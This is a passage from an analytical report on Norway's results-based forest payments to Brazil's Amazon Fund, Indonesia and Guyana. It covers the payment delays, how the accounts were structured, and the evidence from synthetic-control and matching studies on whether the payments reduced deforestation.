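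Norway seems to have made no payment for the year to July 2025. Its embassy put its total contributions at 9.4 billion kroner before the latest announcement, according to Veja's *A nova doação milionária da Noruega ao Fundo Amazônia*. The 8.3 billion that Norway paid up to 2018 and the donations announced in 2023 and 2024 account for all of that. The two governments reaffirmed their partnership at the climate conference in Belém in November 2025 (Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment, *Brazil and Norway reinforce their bilateral climate, forests and biodiversity partnership*, 2025), but Norway's large promise there went to the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, a separate fund that Brazil had proposed.

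The table combines these payments with the Norwegian government's own list for the years before the break:

| Forest year, August to July | Cleared (km²) | Norway's payment (NOK) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 7,893 | 350 million |
| 2016/17 | 6,947 | 600 million |
| 2017/18 | about 7,540 | None; suspended in August 2019 |
| 2018/19 to 2021/22 | about 11,400 a year | None |
| 2022/23 | about 9,060 | More than 500 million, for January to November 2023 |
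| 2023/24 | 6,518 | 670 million |
| 2024/25 | 5,731 | Apparently none |
| 2025/26 | 3,335 (estimate) | 600 million announced |

Brazil cleared about half as much in 2025/26 as in 2023/24, yet Norway's payment was 70 million kroner smaller.

### The payment announced in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Norway announced a donation of 600 million kroner (63.58 million dollars), according to a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus News Agency's *H Noρβηγία ανακοίνωσε δωρεά 63,5 εκ δολαρίων στο Ταμείο για Αμαζόνιο* (2026). The donation was based on a deforestation figure of 3,335 km².

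News reports disagree about which year the deforestation estimate of 3,335 km² describes. Veja's report on the donation assigns it to the forest year 2024/25, but INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026) gives it for 2026, and Sampi's *Amazônia e cerrado têm menor desmatamento já registrado* (2026) gives the exact period as 1 August 2025 to 31 July 2026. INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025) gave 5,796 km² for the year before, but the figure now in use is 5,731 km². Most reports quote the 41.8 percent drop from 5,731 to 3,335 km².

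The totals also vary. Correio da Amazônia's *Noruega anuncia doação de R$ 350 milhões ao Fundo Amazônia* reports 5.5 billion reais in donations since 2008, while iG reports 5.64 billion. The difference may come only from rounding or from which contracts each counts. O Dia's *Na COP31, Noruega anuncia aporte de R$ 350 milhões ao Fundo Amazônia* (2026) says that the fund reached 7.8 billion reais of investment between 2023 and 2025, but the government's chart shows about half that for those years. The chart gives 7.7 billion, adjusted for inflation, as the amount committed over the fund's whole life, so O Dia probably attached a lifetime total to the wrong period.

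Estimates of the avoided emissions differ even more. BNDES estimates 1.2 billion tonnes since 2023, and the Climate Observatory, a network of Brazilian environmental groups, calculates 2.238 billion from DETER alerts, according to Veja. Norway's payment doesn't depend on either total.

The transfer depends on a final check, probably the technical committee's certification of the result based on INPE's estimate. The check can't be INPE's final figure, which Exame's *Desmatamento cai 41% na Amazônia e 23% no Cerrado* (2026) reports is due only in the first half of 2027. The difference between the two figures matters little this time. INPE raised its 2024 estimate by 3.7 percent, but it would have to raise the 2026 estimate by 37 percent before 2026 stopped being the lowest year on record.

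The condition therefore protects Norway against a serious mistake but has almost no effect on the price. The condition also doesn't cover events after July. Drought and fire hit the state of Amazonas in the autumn of 2026. Any forest cleared there since August will count in the next forest year, and PRODES doesn't record all fire damage to standing trees.

BNDES has committed 93.8 million reais from the Amazon Fund to preventing and fighting fires in 154 federal conservation areas, according to TNOnline's *BNDES libera mais R$ 93,8 milhões do Fundo Amazônia*. Norway had not yet paid its 600 million kroner when it announced the money, and iG reported that the transfer was due by the end of 2026.

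Norway made its announcement 15 days after Lula defeated Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, in the second round of Brazil's presidential election. Lula's win makes a break like that of 2019 less likely for another four years. But Congress can weaken enforcement without a change of president. According to Sampi, it is advancing a bill to restrict Ibama's power to act against clearing on the basis of satellite images, one of the tools the previous government stopped using.

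## Why did money earned by Indonesia and Guyana go unpaid for years?

Indonesia and Guyana waited years for their money even though independent verifiers had confirmed their results and Norway had announced how much it would pay. Indonesia received its first payment more than five years after the end of the forest year in which it had earned the money. Guyana's government waited until 2023 for money it had earned in 2011 and 2012. Norway stopped paying Brazil after a new government there abolished the committees that ran the Amazon Fund, but nothing like that happened in Indonesia or Guyana.

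The obstacle for both countries was how they could spend the money. Norway had agreed on what Indonesia and Guyana must do to earn a payment, but it also wanted to know where the money would go.

### How Indonesia's first agreement ended

Norway and Indonesia signed their letter of intent in Oslo in May 2010, with up to 1 billion dollars on offer. Norway began by paying for preparation. The Norwegian Ministry of the Environment lists 306 million kroner between 2010 and 2014 for new institutions and reforms, including maps of Indonesia's forests and peatlands. It lists another 110 million in 2015 through the United Nations Development Programme, partly to prevent fires. By the end of 2016 Norway had spent 920 million kroner on Indonesia, but the ministry doesn't describe any of it as payment for reduced emissions.

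In 2019 Norway and Indonesia agreed how to measure and check Indonesia's results, and that October Indonesia launched an Environment Fund (BPDLH) that could receive the money. In 2020 Norway promised 56 million dollars for 11.2 million tonnes of emissions avoided in 2016/17. On 10 September 2021 Indonesia's foreign ministry ended the eleven-year-old agreement, under which Norway had made no payments for results.

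Indonesia said that it had done its part and Norway had not. Aqil (2021), in *RI, Norway clash over $1 billion REDD deal*, quoted the deputy environment minister, Alue Dohong, as complaining that Indonesia had "not received a single cent". Dohong said that even after Norway had verified the result, it added requirements that were not in the agreement. It asked for documents showing how Indonesia would spend the money and sent a team to examine BPDLH.

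Norway's government replied that the two sides were still negotiating a legal agreement on the transfer. It called the talks "constructive and progressing well" up to the day Indonesia announced the termination, according to Mongabay, an environmental news site. A spokeswoman for the Norwegian ministry did not immediately comment on the extra requirements, but said Norway no longer had any mechanism for paying because Indonesia had ended the partnership.

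Both accounts could be true. Norway may have been negotiating in good faith about conditions that Indonesia thought Norway had no right to raise. Indonesia thought Norway owed the money once the verifier had confirmed the result, whereas Norway acted as if it owed nothing until the two governments had also signed a contract on how the money would be used.

Indonesia could afford to leave its agreement with Norway. Its environment minister said in 2022 that the country was spending over 300 million dollars a year of its own money on its forest plan. Norway's 56 million dollars was less than a fifth of that. The director of BPDLH, Indonesia's environment fund, told Aqil that losing the money would not disturb the fund's programmes because other donors had also promised funding.

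### Why Norway's aid rules followed the money

Arild Angelsen, an economist at the Norwegian University of Life Sciences, attributed the dispute to Norway's use of its development aid budget (Coca 2021, *Why Norway’s $1B agreement to protect Indonesia's forest failed*). He said Indonesia insisted on deciding both how to achieve results and how to spend the payment, but Norwegian authorities have to be able to follow aid money and check that the recipient spends it well.

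Norway had described its payment to Indonesia as a reward for results but had taken the money from a budget with the rules of aid. If Norway was paying for avoided emissions, it had received what it was paying for by July 2017, and Indonesia could reasonably treat the money as its own, as employees do with their wages. If Norway was giving aid, it could reasonably ask what the aid would achieve.

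Angelsen's article *REDD+ as Result‐based Aid* explains why forest payments came out of aid budgets when the expected carbon market did not appear. Aid agencies could already transfer money to forest countries and had forestry projects they could relabel. Counting the payments as aid also helped donors reach international aid targets. Norway therefore benefited from classifying the payments as aid, but this later made it harder for Norway to pay.

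The Norwegian ministry had reason to be cautious. In its 2018 *Investigation of Norway's International Climate and Forest Initiative*, the Office of the Auditor General of Norway urged the ministry to manage the risk of fraud among its main recipients. The auditor also wanted better information on social and environmental safeguards, specifically for results-based payments. Sending 56 million dollars to a two-year-old Indonesian agency without checking it would have gone against that advice. But Norway could have made those checks before it announced the payment in 2020.

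The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility took that approach in an agreement with Indonesia, signed in December 2020 and worth up to 110 million dollars. André Rodrigues de Aquino, a World Bank specialist, told Coca that the agreement included a timeline, a method for verifying reductions and a jointly approved plan for sharing the money. The Bank imposed conditions on spending, as Norway did, but Indonesia knew them before it presented its results for payment.

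### What the 2022 agreement changed

Mongabay quoted Indonesia's environment minister, Siti Nurbaya Bakar, as saying that Norway proposed a new partnership in a letter of 5 August 2022. By then Norway had a new government, elected three days after Indonesia ended the old deal. The two countries signed a memorandum in Jakarta on 12 September.

According to *New bilateral partnership between Indonesia and Norway* (Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment, 2022), Indonesia sets the strategy and manages the money, and Norway pays into BPDLH each year as verifiers confirm results. The money supports Indonesia's own plan for its forests and other land to absorb 140 million tonnes more carbon dioxide a year than they emit by 2030.

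On 19 October 2022, Norway and Indonesia concluded the contract on the use of the money that they had failed to conclude in 2021. BPDLH's president said in *Contribution Agreement Concluded* (2022), published by Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment, that the contract has 21 items, including transparency, compliance and the settlement of disputes, and that Indonesia carries it out under its own laws. Norway agreed to pay the 56 million dollars within ten working days. It kept some control, but now relied on general rules for the whole fund. In one programme of small grants to local communities, for example, BPDLH chooses who gets the money.

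Indonesia gave something up in return. In 2020 Norway had agreed to pay for every eligible tonne, but under the 2022 memorandum it pays for "a portion" of the verified reductions. The portion turned out to be small:

| Payment | Forest year | Sum (million dollars) | Date | Tonnes bought at 5 dollars (million) | Payable tonnes that AENOR verified (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2016/17 | 56 | October 2022 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
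| Second and third | 2017/18 and 2018/19 | 100 | Announced December 2023 | 20.0 | 185.5 |
| Fourth | 2019/20 | 60 | Announced December 2024 | 12.0 | 133.1 |
| Total | | 216 | | 43.2 | 329.8 |

The sums and years for the first three payments come from *Indonesia and Norway strengthen joint efforts to beat climate change* (2023), published by Norway's Office of the Prime Minister, and those for the fourth come from the Indonesian news agency Antara. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia to receive 60 million from Norway for limiting deforestation* (2024) dates the ceremony for the fourth payment to 10 December, when the money was still on its way. *Indonesia and Norway Step Up Support for Local Climate Champions*, from Norway's forest initiative, NICFI, confirms the total. The tonnes bought match the 43.2 million given for the four years in *Norway allocates USD 216 million for Indonesian forests*,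 which presents them as Indonesia's whole reduction. The table leaves out a fifth contribution, which the two governments announced at the Antalya climate conference in November 2026. JPNN quoted an Indonesian presidential envoy at the conference who put it at 100 million dollars.

After the first year, Norway bought about a tenth of the verified tonnes. It had won control over how much it paid, while Indonesia had won control over how the money was spent. Norway also capped the 100 million dollars at 1.2 billion kroner, so Indonesia would have received less if the krone had weakened past 12 to the dollar.

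Payments now arrive sooner after a verifier reports. AENOR finished checking 2017/18 and 2018/19 in 2023, and Norway announced payment that December. But the fourth payment still came more than four years after the end of its forest year. Most of the delay now comes from slow reporting and verification, which the 2021 break probably also held up.

Indonesian officials have since changed their account of how the first agreement ended. At a book launch at the forestry ministry in July 2026, the book's chief editor, Haruni Krisnawati, said that institutional difficulties and differing views had led the two countries to agree to end it, according to JPNN. RRI's *Indonesia–Norway Partnership Showcases Results-Based Climate Financing Model* (2026) reported that she called the ending the start of a "more equal and mature partnership". This account suits two governments that are working together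 again, but the statements of 2021 don't support a mutual decision. Indonesia notified the Norwegian embassy and then announced the termination, while Norway said that the talks were going well.

### How money left Guyana's fund

In 2009, Norway offered Guyana support that could reach 250 million dollars by 2015 if Guyana achieved the results and "other elements of the partnership fall into place", according to the Norwegian government's *Guyana and Norway enter into partnership to protect Guyana’s tropical forests*. The World Bank became trustee of the Guyana REDD+ Investment Fund in October 2010, on terms set out in the Bank's *Administration Agreement (Guyana REDD-Plus Investment Fund)* (2010). Norway and the Bank signed the agreement, but Guyana was not a party to it, although the money was for Guyana.

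Before Guyana could spend a dollar that it had earned, the money had to pass through several stages:

1. Verifiers confirmed Guyana's results, which set the most that Norway could pay.
2. Guyana prepared a project together with the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) or a United Nations agency.
3. A steering committee approved the project. Its members were Guyana and Norway, and they decided by consensus, so either could block a project.
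4. The agencies estimated what they would spend over the next twelve months, and Norway deposited that amount or the amount Guyana had earned, whichever was lower.
5. The World Bank transferred the money to the agency, which paid it out under its own rules on purchasing, fraud and environmental harm.

Guyana could not put the money into its general budget. Under this design, Norway could hold money that Guyana had earned until an agency was ready to spend it.

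In December 2010 Guyana's president, Bharrat Jagdeo, complained that his country had met the conditions for payment a year earlier and had "not seen a single cent expended". He blamed the World Bank, according to Kaieteur News (2010). Norway's prime minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said on the same panel that he could lose votes if Norwegians didn't see results from the money. Both leaders needed visible results, but the rules that reassured Norwegian voters about how the money would be spent also delayed its release.

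By the end of November 2012 Norway had deposited 69.8 million dollars and the fund had released 13 percent of it, according to REDD-Monitor's *Why is Norway paying Guyana for REDD?* (2013). At that point a Norwegian parliamentary rule made the delay worse by barring further payments until the fund had used a significant part of its money. Per Fredrik Pharo, then head of Norway's forest initiative, said the rule was general and not specific to Guyana. Slow projects therefore stopped new deposits, no matter how little forest Guyana had cleared.

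In December 2012 Norway approved 45 million dollars for Guyana's 2011 results but did not deposit the money. An official described this as a joint decision to wait until the two governments had improved how they funded projects, according to Stabroek News' *Norway pay-outs delayed until financing mechanisms improved*.

Observers disagreed about whether the system was working. In the Center for Global Development's *Assessing performance based payments forest conservation*, Nancy Birdsall and Jonah Busch judged that the payments had "functioned as designed", with about 115 million dollars approved. A critic named Palmer replied on REDD-Monitor that Norway's finance ministry had blocked all payments into the fund after April 2011. Norway did approve payments based on measured results, as Birdsall and Busch said, but it no longer transferred the money after approving it.

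Auditors from the Rainforest Alliance found in 2012 that Guyana had fully met only three of ten governance goals and had failed to meet the one on protecting indigenous people's rights, so Norway had good reason to attach conditions to its money. But the auditors also found that the fund's slowness had delayed important work and made the people it was meant to help sceptical. The delays were holding back some of the reforms that Norway was waiting for.

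### Eighty million dollars for a dam without a developer

Guyana wanted to spend much of the money on the hydropower plant at Amaila Falls. The plant would cost at least 840 million dollars, and Guyana planned to buy a share in it with 80 million from Norway. Norway transferred the 80 million to the IDB in two parts around the turn of 2015. It came from the 45 million dollars for 2011 and another 35 million for 2012, which Guyana's president had announced in October 2014 (Kaieteur News, 2014).

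By June 2015 the plant had been without a developer for about two years, since the company that was going to build it pulled out, according to a Development Today article that Kaieteur News (2015) reprinted. An IDB official confirmed that the plant was not among the bank's planned projects. Norway had nevertheless agreed that the IDB would hold the money until July 2016, and extended the deadline twice that year.

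The transfer let Norway count the 80 million as paid without adding to the idle balance in the World Bank fund, which its parliament's rule discouraged. *REDD+ as performance-based aid*, an earlier version of Angelsen's article, lists pressure on donors to spend as one difficulty of this kind of aid. That pressure may have played a part, but Guyana had also asked for the dam, and its government made the plant the centrepiece of its strategy.

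Guyana's next government dropped the project. In July 2018 the minister of state, Joseph Harmon, returned from Oslo and said that Norway had agreed to release the money for solar power (Kaieteur News, 2018). The IDB approved a solar programme four years later. The first money was due to reach Guyana's government in June 2023, according to *Norwegian result-based climate aid earned by Guyana a decade ago* (Usher, 2023).

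Guyana and the Inter-American Development Bank still describe the money differently. The bank's *Guyana Utility Scale Solar Photovoltaic Program (Guysol)* lists it as an investment grant from a fund called "Norwegian Grant to Guyana". The Guyana High Commission in South Africa's *Guyana gets US$83.3M for renewable energy projects* reports that Guyana's finance minister, Ashni Singh, said the project was being paid for with revenue the Guyanese people had earned, not with a loan or a grant. Indonesia made much the same argument in 2021.

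### A payment announced five days before an election

On 6 May 2015 Norway announced another 40 million dollars for Guyana's results in 2013 (Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment, *Norway announces new contribution of US$40 to Guyana*, 2015). On 8 May, three days before Guyana's election, its government declared "receipt" of the money in a press release, *Guyana receives US$40 million payment from Norway for climate services* (2015), although it had received nothing. The government lost the election after 23 years in power.

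A political adviser at Norway's climate ministry denied any intention of influencing the vote and said the ministry had followed its normal procedures. The dates make this plausible, since the verifier did not report on 2013 until April. But Norway could have avoided the suspicion by waiting a week.

Norway held the money back after the election. Elisabeth Brinck Sand, a ministry official, said Norway would not transfer it until the two governments had discussed whether Guyana would keep its low-carbon strategy. But Guyana had already earned the money by limiting forest clearing in 2013 under the previous government, and the new government's decisions could not change that result. By making payment depend on future policy, Norway treated money owed for past results as ordinary conditional aid.

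Norway kept the 40 million for more than four years. In September 2019, ministers from the two countries met in New York and agreed that Guyana had fulfilled its commitments. Norway would pay the remaining money, about 50 million dollars, according to *The Cooperative Republic of Guyana and The Kingdom of Norway meet* (2019), published by Guyana's Department of Public Information. The World Bank fund received it in December.

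### How much did Guyana get?

The announced payments add up to about 200 million dollars:

| Result for | Announced (million dollars) | Transferred by Norway | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 30 | 2010 | World Bank fund |
| 2010 | 40 | 2011 | World Bank fund |
| 2011 | 45 | Around the turn of 2015 | IDB |
| 2012 | 35 | Around the turn of 2015 | IDB |
| 2013 | 40 | December 2019 | World Bank fund |
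| 2014 | About 10.5 | December 2019 | World Bank fund |

Norway transferred about 194 million dollars: 69.8 million in the first two payments, 80 million to the IDB, and 43.9 million in the last transfer, which Stabroek News reported as 393.4 million kroner. Development Today counted the first 30 million as a grant, not a payment for results.

The last transfer was smaller than the 50 million dollars that the ministers had announced, apparently because the krone had fallen. The 300 million kroner that Norway promised in 2015 was worth 40 million dollars then but 33.5 million in December 2019, at about 9 kroner to the dollar, so the delay cost Guyana about 6.5 million dollars. The other 93.4 million kroner of the transfer was worth 10.4 million dollars, which matches the roughly 10.5 million that Harmon had given for the sixth payment.

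In *Breakthrough in Norway-Guyana forest deal after eight-year delay* (2019), Development Today feared a loss of over 25 million dollars, but the money at the IDB seems to have kept its value. The bank's solar programme is worth 83.3 million dollars, slightly more than Norway had transferred.

In 2022 the Norwegian government put the total higher, at 1.5 billion kroner (about 220 million dollars), which is the most it had promised in kroner. The recorded transfers come to between 1.36 and 1.38 billion, which is 120 to 140 million kroner less, or roughly 16 to 18 million dollars at the 2015 exchange rate. Kaieteur News reported in 2018 that Norway had penalised Guyana 18 million dollars for missing targets, and in 2019 it quoted an official who put the penalty at 15 million. Norway's total therefore probably includes money that it deducted.

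The amount that reached projects differs from all of these totals. In June 2015 Norway and Guyana described 190 million dollars as earned. Norway had transferred 150 million of it, and agencies had spent 31 million on projects in Guyana.

In its latest report, for the end of 2025, the World Bank records 14.2 million dollars of investment income on top of the 113.72 million that Norway deposited. It has transferred 117.81 million, including 1.38 million for its own costs as trustee. The other 10.1 million is still in the fund, fifteen years after Norway's first deposit. The Bank made no transfers to projects during the reporting period, and the committee approved no new ones.

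### What a delay does to the price

A late payment is worth less to the recipient, even if the payer has already handed over the money. Suppose again that a year of restraint costs the recipient 60 and is worth 100 to the payer, and that both have a discount factor of 0.9. If the recipient gets the money at the end of the year, any price from 60 to 90 can sustain the deal. If the payer deposits the money on time but the recipient can't use it for another three years, the price has to be at least 82. With a four-year wait, it would have to be at least 91, which is more than the payer could be trusted to pay, so the deal fails.

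At the same discount factor, the money Guyana earned in 2011 and 2012 had lost about two-thirds of its value by 2023, when Guyana could first use it. Guyana kept to the agreement anyway, probably because leaving most of its forest alone cost it far less than the payments were worth. A recipient giving up substantial income each year would have had good reason to stop.

### Why none of these accounts was escrow

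Escrow protects the recipient from default because the payer deposits the money before the recipient performs. Guyana's fund was a controlled account, whose owner needs someone else's approval to withdraw money. Norway paid in only after Guyana had performed, and it could then block any project it disliked. This protected Norway against misuse of the money but did not protect Guyana against late payment or nonpayment.

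Guyana's position was weak under the World Bank's administration agreement. Guyana was the "beneficial owner" of the money but could withdraw it only on the agreement's terms. Norway could cancel, on three months' notice, any part of its contribution that the committee hadn't yet assigned to a project, and the Bank would then have to return that part. An escrow agent couldn't have returned money to a payer in this way once the recipient had performed. The Bank also accepted none of the general duties that the law usually places on a trustee. Norway doesn't seem to have used its power to cancel, since the Bank's total matches the sum of Norway's deposits.

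| | Escrow | Guyana's World Bank fund | Indonesia's fund since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the payer deposits the money | Before performance | After verification | After verification |
| What the recipient needs in order to use it | Proof of the agreed result | A project that Norway also approves | A use that fits its own forest plan and the contract with Norway |
| What can still go wrong for the recipient | A dispute over the proof | Late deposits, a blocked project or a cancelled contribution | Late deposits, or payment for only a few of the tonnes |

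Escrow would have helped Indonesia most. Norway would have had to settle its questions about BPDLH, Indonesia's environment fund, before depositing the money, at a time when Indonesia could still have refused the terms and cleared more forest. By 2020 Indonesia had already delivered its result and could only threaten to end the partnership.

Guyana would have gained less from escrow alone. If Norway had deposited the full 1.5 billion kroner in 2009 but the escrow agent could release it only for approved projects, much of the money would still have been held for a dam that was not under construction. To use its money promptly, Guyana also needed simpler withdrawal conditions.

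## Did the payments reduce deforestation?

A verifier can confirm that a country cleared less forest than its baseline, but not that the payment was the reason. The payment caused the reduction only if three things are true. Clearing must be lower than it would otherwise have been. Government policy must explain the difference, rather than, for example, a fall in the price of gold or beef. And the government must have adopted the policy because of the payment, since a payment for something ministers would have done anyway only rewards their decision.

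The evidence is weakest on whether the payments changed policy. Satellite images show fairly well how much forest disappeared, and economists can estimate a policy's effect by comparing the land it covered with similar land it did not cover. But only a few governments have responded to an offer like Norway's, and ministers often have reasons to exaggerate or deny foreign influence.

### Guyana and a synthetic Guyana

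Deforestation in Guyana rose after the deal with Norway, so the payments can only have helped by limiting the increase. At the time, high gold prices were drawing miners into forests throughout the Amazon.

In *Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss*, Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019) estimated how much forest Guyana would have lost without the deal by building a "synthetic" Guyana, a weighted mixture of other countries that resembled the real country before the deal. In an invented example, Guyana loses 10 units of forest in one year and 12 in the next, both before the deal. Country A loses 20 and then 24, and country B loses 5 and then 6, so a mixture of one-third A and two-thirds B matches Guyana's losses. After the deal starts, A loses 30 and B loses 9, so the mixture loses 16. If Guyana loses only 12, the deal appears to have saved 4 units, or a quarter of the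 expected loss.

Researchers compared Guyana with a mixture of countries such as Suriname and Gabon, which also have a lot of forest and little clearing. According to Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD+ payments stopped* (2019), they used University of Maryland satellite data for 2000 to 2017 and accounted for mining profits, farming and population. They found that the programme reduced tree cover loss by 35 percent between 2010 and 2015, avoiding 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. They also found that gold prices had less effect on clearing than they would have had without the deal.

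If the estimate is right, Norway's 194 million dollars in transfers came to about 15 dollars per tonne saved, three times the official price. The payment formula would have credited Guyana with far more savings than the estimate does, about 12 million tonnes for a single year with the 0.275 percent baseline.

The method assumes that the deal didn't affect the comparison countries, which is doubtful for Suriname. The Local, a news site, reported that clearing rose there during the deal because gold prospectors moved in from Guyana. If so, the researchers counted some displaced clearing as a saving. In the example above, if 3 of the 30 units that A lost were due to miners who had left Guyana, the mixture should have lost 15 units instead of 16, and the deal saved 3. The worldwide saving would be smaller still, because the miners kept clearing forest. Roopsind told Mongabay that his team had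 found no satisfactory way to measure this displacement.

### What happened after 2015

Roopsind and colleagues also found that tree loss more than doubled once the payments ended, and in 2016 it overtook the loss in synthetic Guyana. They concluded that forest protection isn't guaranteed without continued payment. Only the chance to earn more ended in 2015, since Norway still owed Guyana about 50 million dollars at that point.

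The Guyana Forestry Commission rejected the finding. Its head of planning, Pradeepa Bholanath, said the University of Maryland data don't separate trees that people cut down from trees that die naturally. Norway's ministry added that a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to parts of South America, had damaged forests across the continent by 2016. The commission uses sharper images, with 10-metre pixels instead of 30-metre ones. It recorded 88.5 km² of clearing in 2017, about 0.048 percent of the forest, according to Mongabay's *Guyana deforestation rate hits 7-year low, officials say* (2018). The rate in 2018 was 0.051 percent.

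El Niño doesn't fully explain the rise in tree loss, because it would also have raised losses in Suriname, and so in synthetic Guyana. The commission was also defending its own government's record. But the Maryland data show losses back at pre-2016 levels in 2018, which looks more like a temporary shock than a lasting return to clearing. Peter Ellis, a forest scientist at The Nature Conservancy, told Mongabay that national figures often differ from the Maryland data and aren't necessarily more accurate.

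The rebuttal also weakens the case that the payments worked. According to The Local, the jump in clearing after 2015 was further proof that the deal had been effective. If the commission is right, there was no jump, and clearing stayed low for at least three years when Guyana could earn nothing more from Norway. Perhaps the deal had changed Guyana's habits for good, or its government was hoping for other buyers. But Guyana might also have kept clearing low without the deal.

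### How could the money have stopped a miner?

In *Guyana's REDD+ Agreement with Norway*, a 2018 working paper for the Center for Global Development, the economist Tim Laing found no significant short-term effect on forest clearing. He found that clearing followed the growth of gold mining. It peaked around 2012 at almost 12 times its average rate for 1990 to 2000, as gold prices rose and Brazilian miners brought in new equipment.

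Laing also found few ways the agreement could have restrained the miners. Guyana's low-carbon strategy aimed to create other kinds of work, which would have affected the forest only slowly and indirectly. The government imposed few firm rules against clearing, and by mid-2013 only 5 percent of the promised money had reached projects through the fund. His most sceptical conclusion, that the agreement had "little overall effect, one way or the other", applies only to clearing in Indigenous communities. He also accepted that nobody could prove the agreement had no effect.

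Laing and Roopsind can both be right, since clearing could have risen by less than it would have without the payments. But there is no account of what Guyana's government did to hold miners back. The Local reported the researchers' explanation that Norway's payment was worth more to the government than the revenue it could expect from gold. The 0.1 percent ceiling on clearing strengthened that motive. But the payment went to the government, while most of the income from gold went to miners and traders. To restrain them, the government would have had to refuse permits or close mines, and Laing found little sign of such measures. He praised the synthetic comparison but suggested another explanation for the gap, that miners now have techniques for extracting more gold from less land.

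The payments could plausibly have reduced deforestation somewhat, since a government that stands to lose 40 million dollars a year has reason to be careful with permits. But the 35 percent estimate comes from a single comparison with a neighbour that the deal may also have affected, and no documented policy explains the result.

### Indonesia's moratorium

The evidence about policy is better for Indonesia. Its partnership with Norway included a moratorium that began in 2011 and stopped district governments from issuing new licences for palm oil, timber and logging in primary forest and on peatland. The moratorium initially covered 69 million hectares. Companies that already had licences there could keep operating.

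*Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective* (Groom, Palmer and Sileci, 2022) tracks squares of forest, each 144 hectares, from 2004 to 2018. The protected land was higher and farther from roads and cities, so companies had less reason to clear it even without the moratorium. To account for this, the study pairs each protected square with an unprotected one that had a similar elevation, slope, distance from roads and past forest cover, then compares how much forest each group lost after 2011.

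Matching doesn't remove every difference, so their stricter estimate also subtracts any gap in the trends that had already opened before 2011. Suppose protected squares lost 5 hectares of forest after the moratorium began and their partners lost 7, an apparent saving of 2 hectares. If the protected squares had already been losing half a hectare less than their partners over a similar period before the moratorium, it saved only 1.5 hectares.

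They also checked whether clearing had moved to the land just outside the boundary, and found no sign that it had. The estimates were:

| | Stricter estimate | Looser estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing avoided on dry land, 2011–2018 | 117,000 hectares | 150,000 hectares |
| Carbon dioxide avoided on dry land, 2011–2018 | 67.8 million tonnes | 86.9 million tonnes |
| Carbon dioxide avoided per year, 2011–2017, all land, including roots | 10.4 million tonnes | 13.0 million tonnes |
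| Norway's first payment ÷ one average year | $5.4 a tonne | $4.3 a tonne |
| Norway's first payment ÷ all seven years | $0.8 a tonne | $0.6 a tonne |

The moratorium had no measurable effect on peatland. Even on dry land, it had saved at most one hectare of forest in each 144-hectare square by 2018. Groom and colleagues attribute this to weak enforcement. Districts redrew the moratorium's boundaries to release forest, and often then licensed it to companies. The national government signed the agreement with Norway, but the districts issued the licences, and there was little sign of a plan to share the money with them. The moratorium also only slowed clearing, so some of the avoided emissions may come later.

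The price of less than 1 dollar a tonne is misleading, because it divides a payment for one year's results by seven years of savings. Norway has since paid 216 million dollars for four years of results. If the moratorium kept saving 10.4 to 13 million tonnes a year, it saved 42 to 52 million tonnes over those four years, at a price of 4 to 5 dollars a tonne. Norway bought 43.2 million tonnes, which is close to the estimated savings largely by luck, because it chose an amount it could afford. If it had bought all 330 million verified payable tonnes, it would have paid for about seven times the estimated savings. The 4 to 5 dollar estimate leaves out the 920 million kroner that Norway had spent on Indonesia by 2016.

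Other policies may have saved more forest. Indonesia restricted clearing on peatland further in 2017 and stopped issuing new palm oil licences nationwide in 2018. Groom and colleagues ended their peatland analysis at 2017 because of these changes, so their results provide little evidence about the steep fall in emissions that followed.

Whether Norway's promise caused the moratorium is harder to judge. The timing suggests that it did, since the moratorium followed within about a year of the two governments signing their letter in May 2010. Groom and colleagues describe the pledge as an incentive to enforce the moratorium, but they tested only the moratorium's effect on the forest. Indonesia made the moratorium permanent in 2019, three years before Norway paid for any result. So if Norway's money influenced Indonesia's government, the promise of payment did so, and by 2019 the policy must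 also have had domestic support.

### Brazil had already cut clearing

INPE recorded 27,772 km² of clearing in the Amazon in 2004, 12,911 in 2008, 7,464 in 2009 and 4,571 in 2012. Nearly two-thirds of the fall between 2004 and 2012 had happened by July 2008, before Norway made its agreement with Brazil, so Norway can't have caused most of it. Almost nine-tenths of the fall had happened by July 2009.

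The Office of the Auditor General of Norway partly credits effective prosecution of illegal loggers for the fall in deforestation in Brazil. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) attributes the fall between 2004 and 2012 to policies Brazil introduced after 2004. These included satellite alerts that showed inspectors where to go. From 2008, banks also had to check that farmers in the Amazon complied with environmental law before lending to them. Brazil adopted these measures without being paid for results, although it may have hoped for foreign support.

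The Amazon Fund counted results from 2006 onwards. About 50 million of the 220 million tonnes that Norway bought for the years up to 2015 date from 2006 to 2009, when the fund barely existed. The payment for those tonnes rewarded reductions Brazil had already made.

Norway could still have helped Brazil keep deforestation low. The auditors found that deforestation stabilised during the partnership, with some yearly variation. But they also found that many of the fund's investments were late, partly because federal and regional authorities hadn't started projects that the fund had approved. Deforestation rose while the fund was frozen from 2019, but this doesn't show that the payments had been working, because the government that froze the fund was also weakening enforcement.

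Studies of individual projects in the Brazilian Amazon disagree. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 2022) cites one that found 50 percent less clearing than at matched sites along the Trans-Amazon Highway, and others that found little impact. West and colleagues compared 26 project sites in six other countries with synthetic comparison sites, and only six projects showed some evidence of reduced clearing. Other researchers dispute how West and colleagues chose the comparison sites. All of these were local projects, so they are weak evidence about payments between governments.

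Randomised trials in Africa test the principle of paying for results more directly. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues report that paying households to clear less worked, while unconditional payments did not. But a government, unlike a household, has to get other people to stop cutting trees.

### What Norway's auditors found

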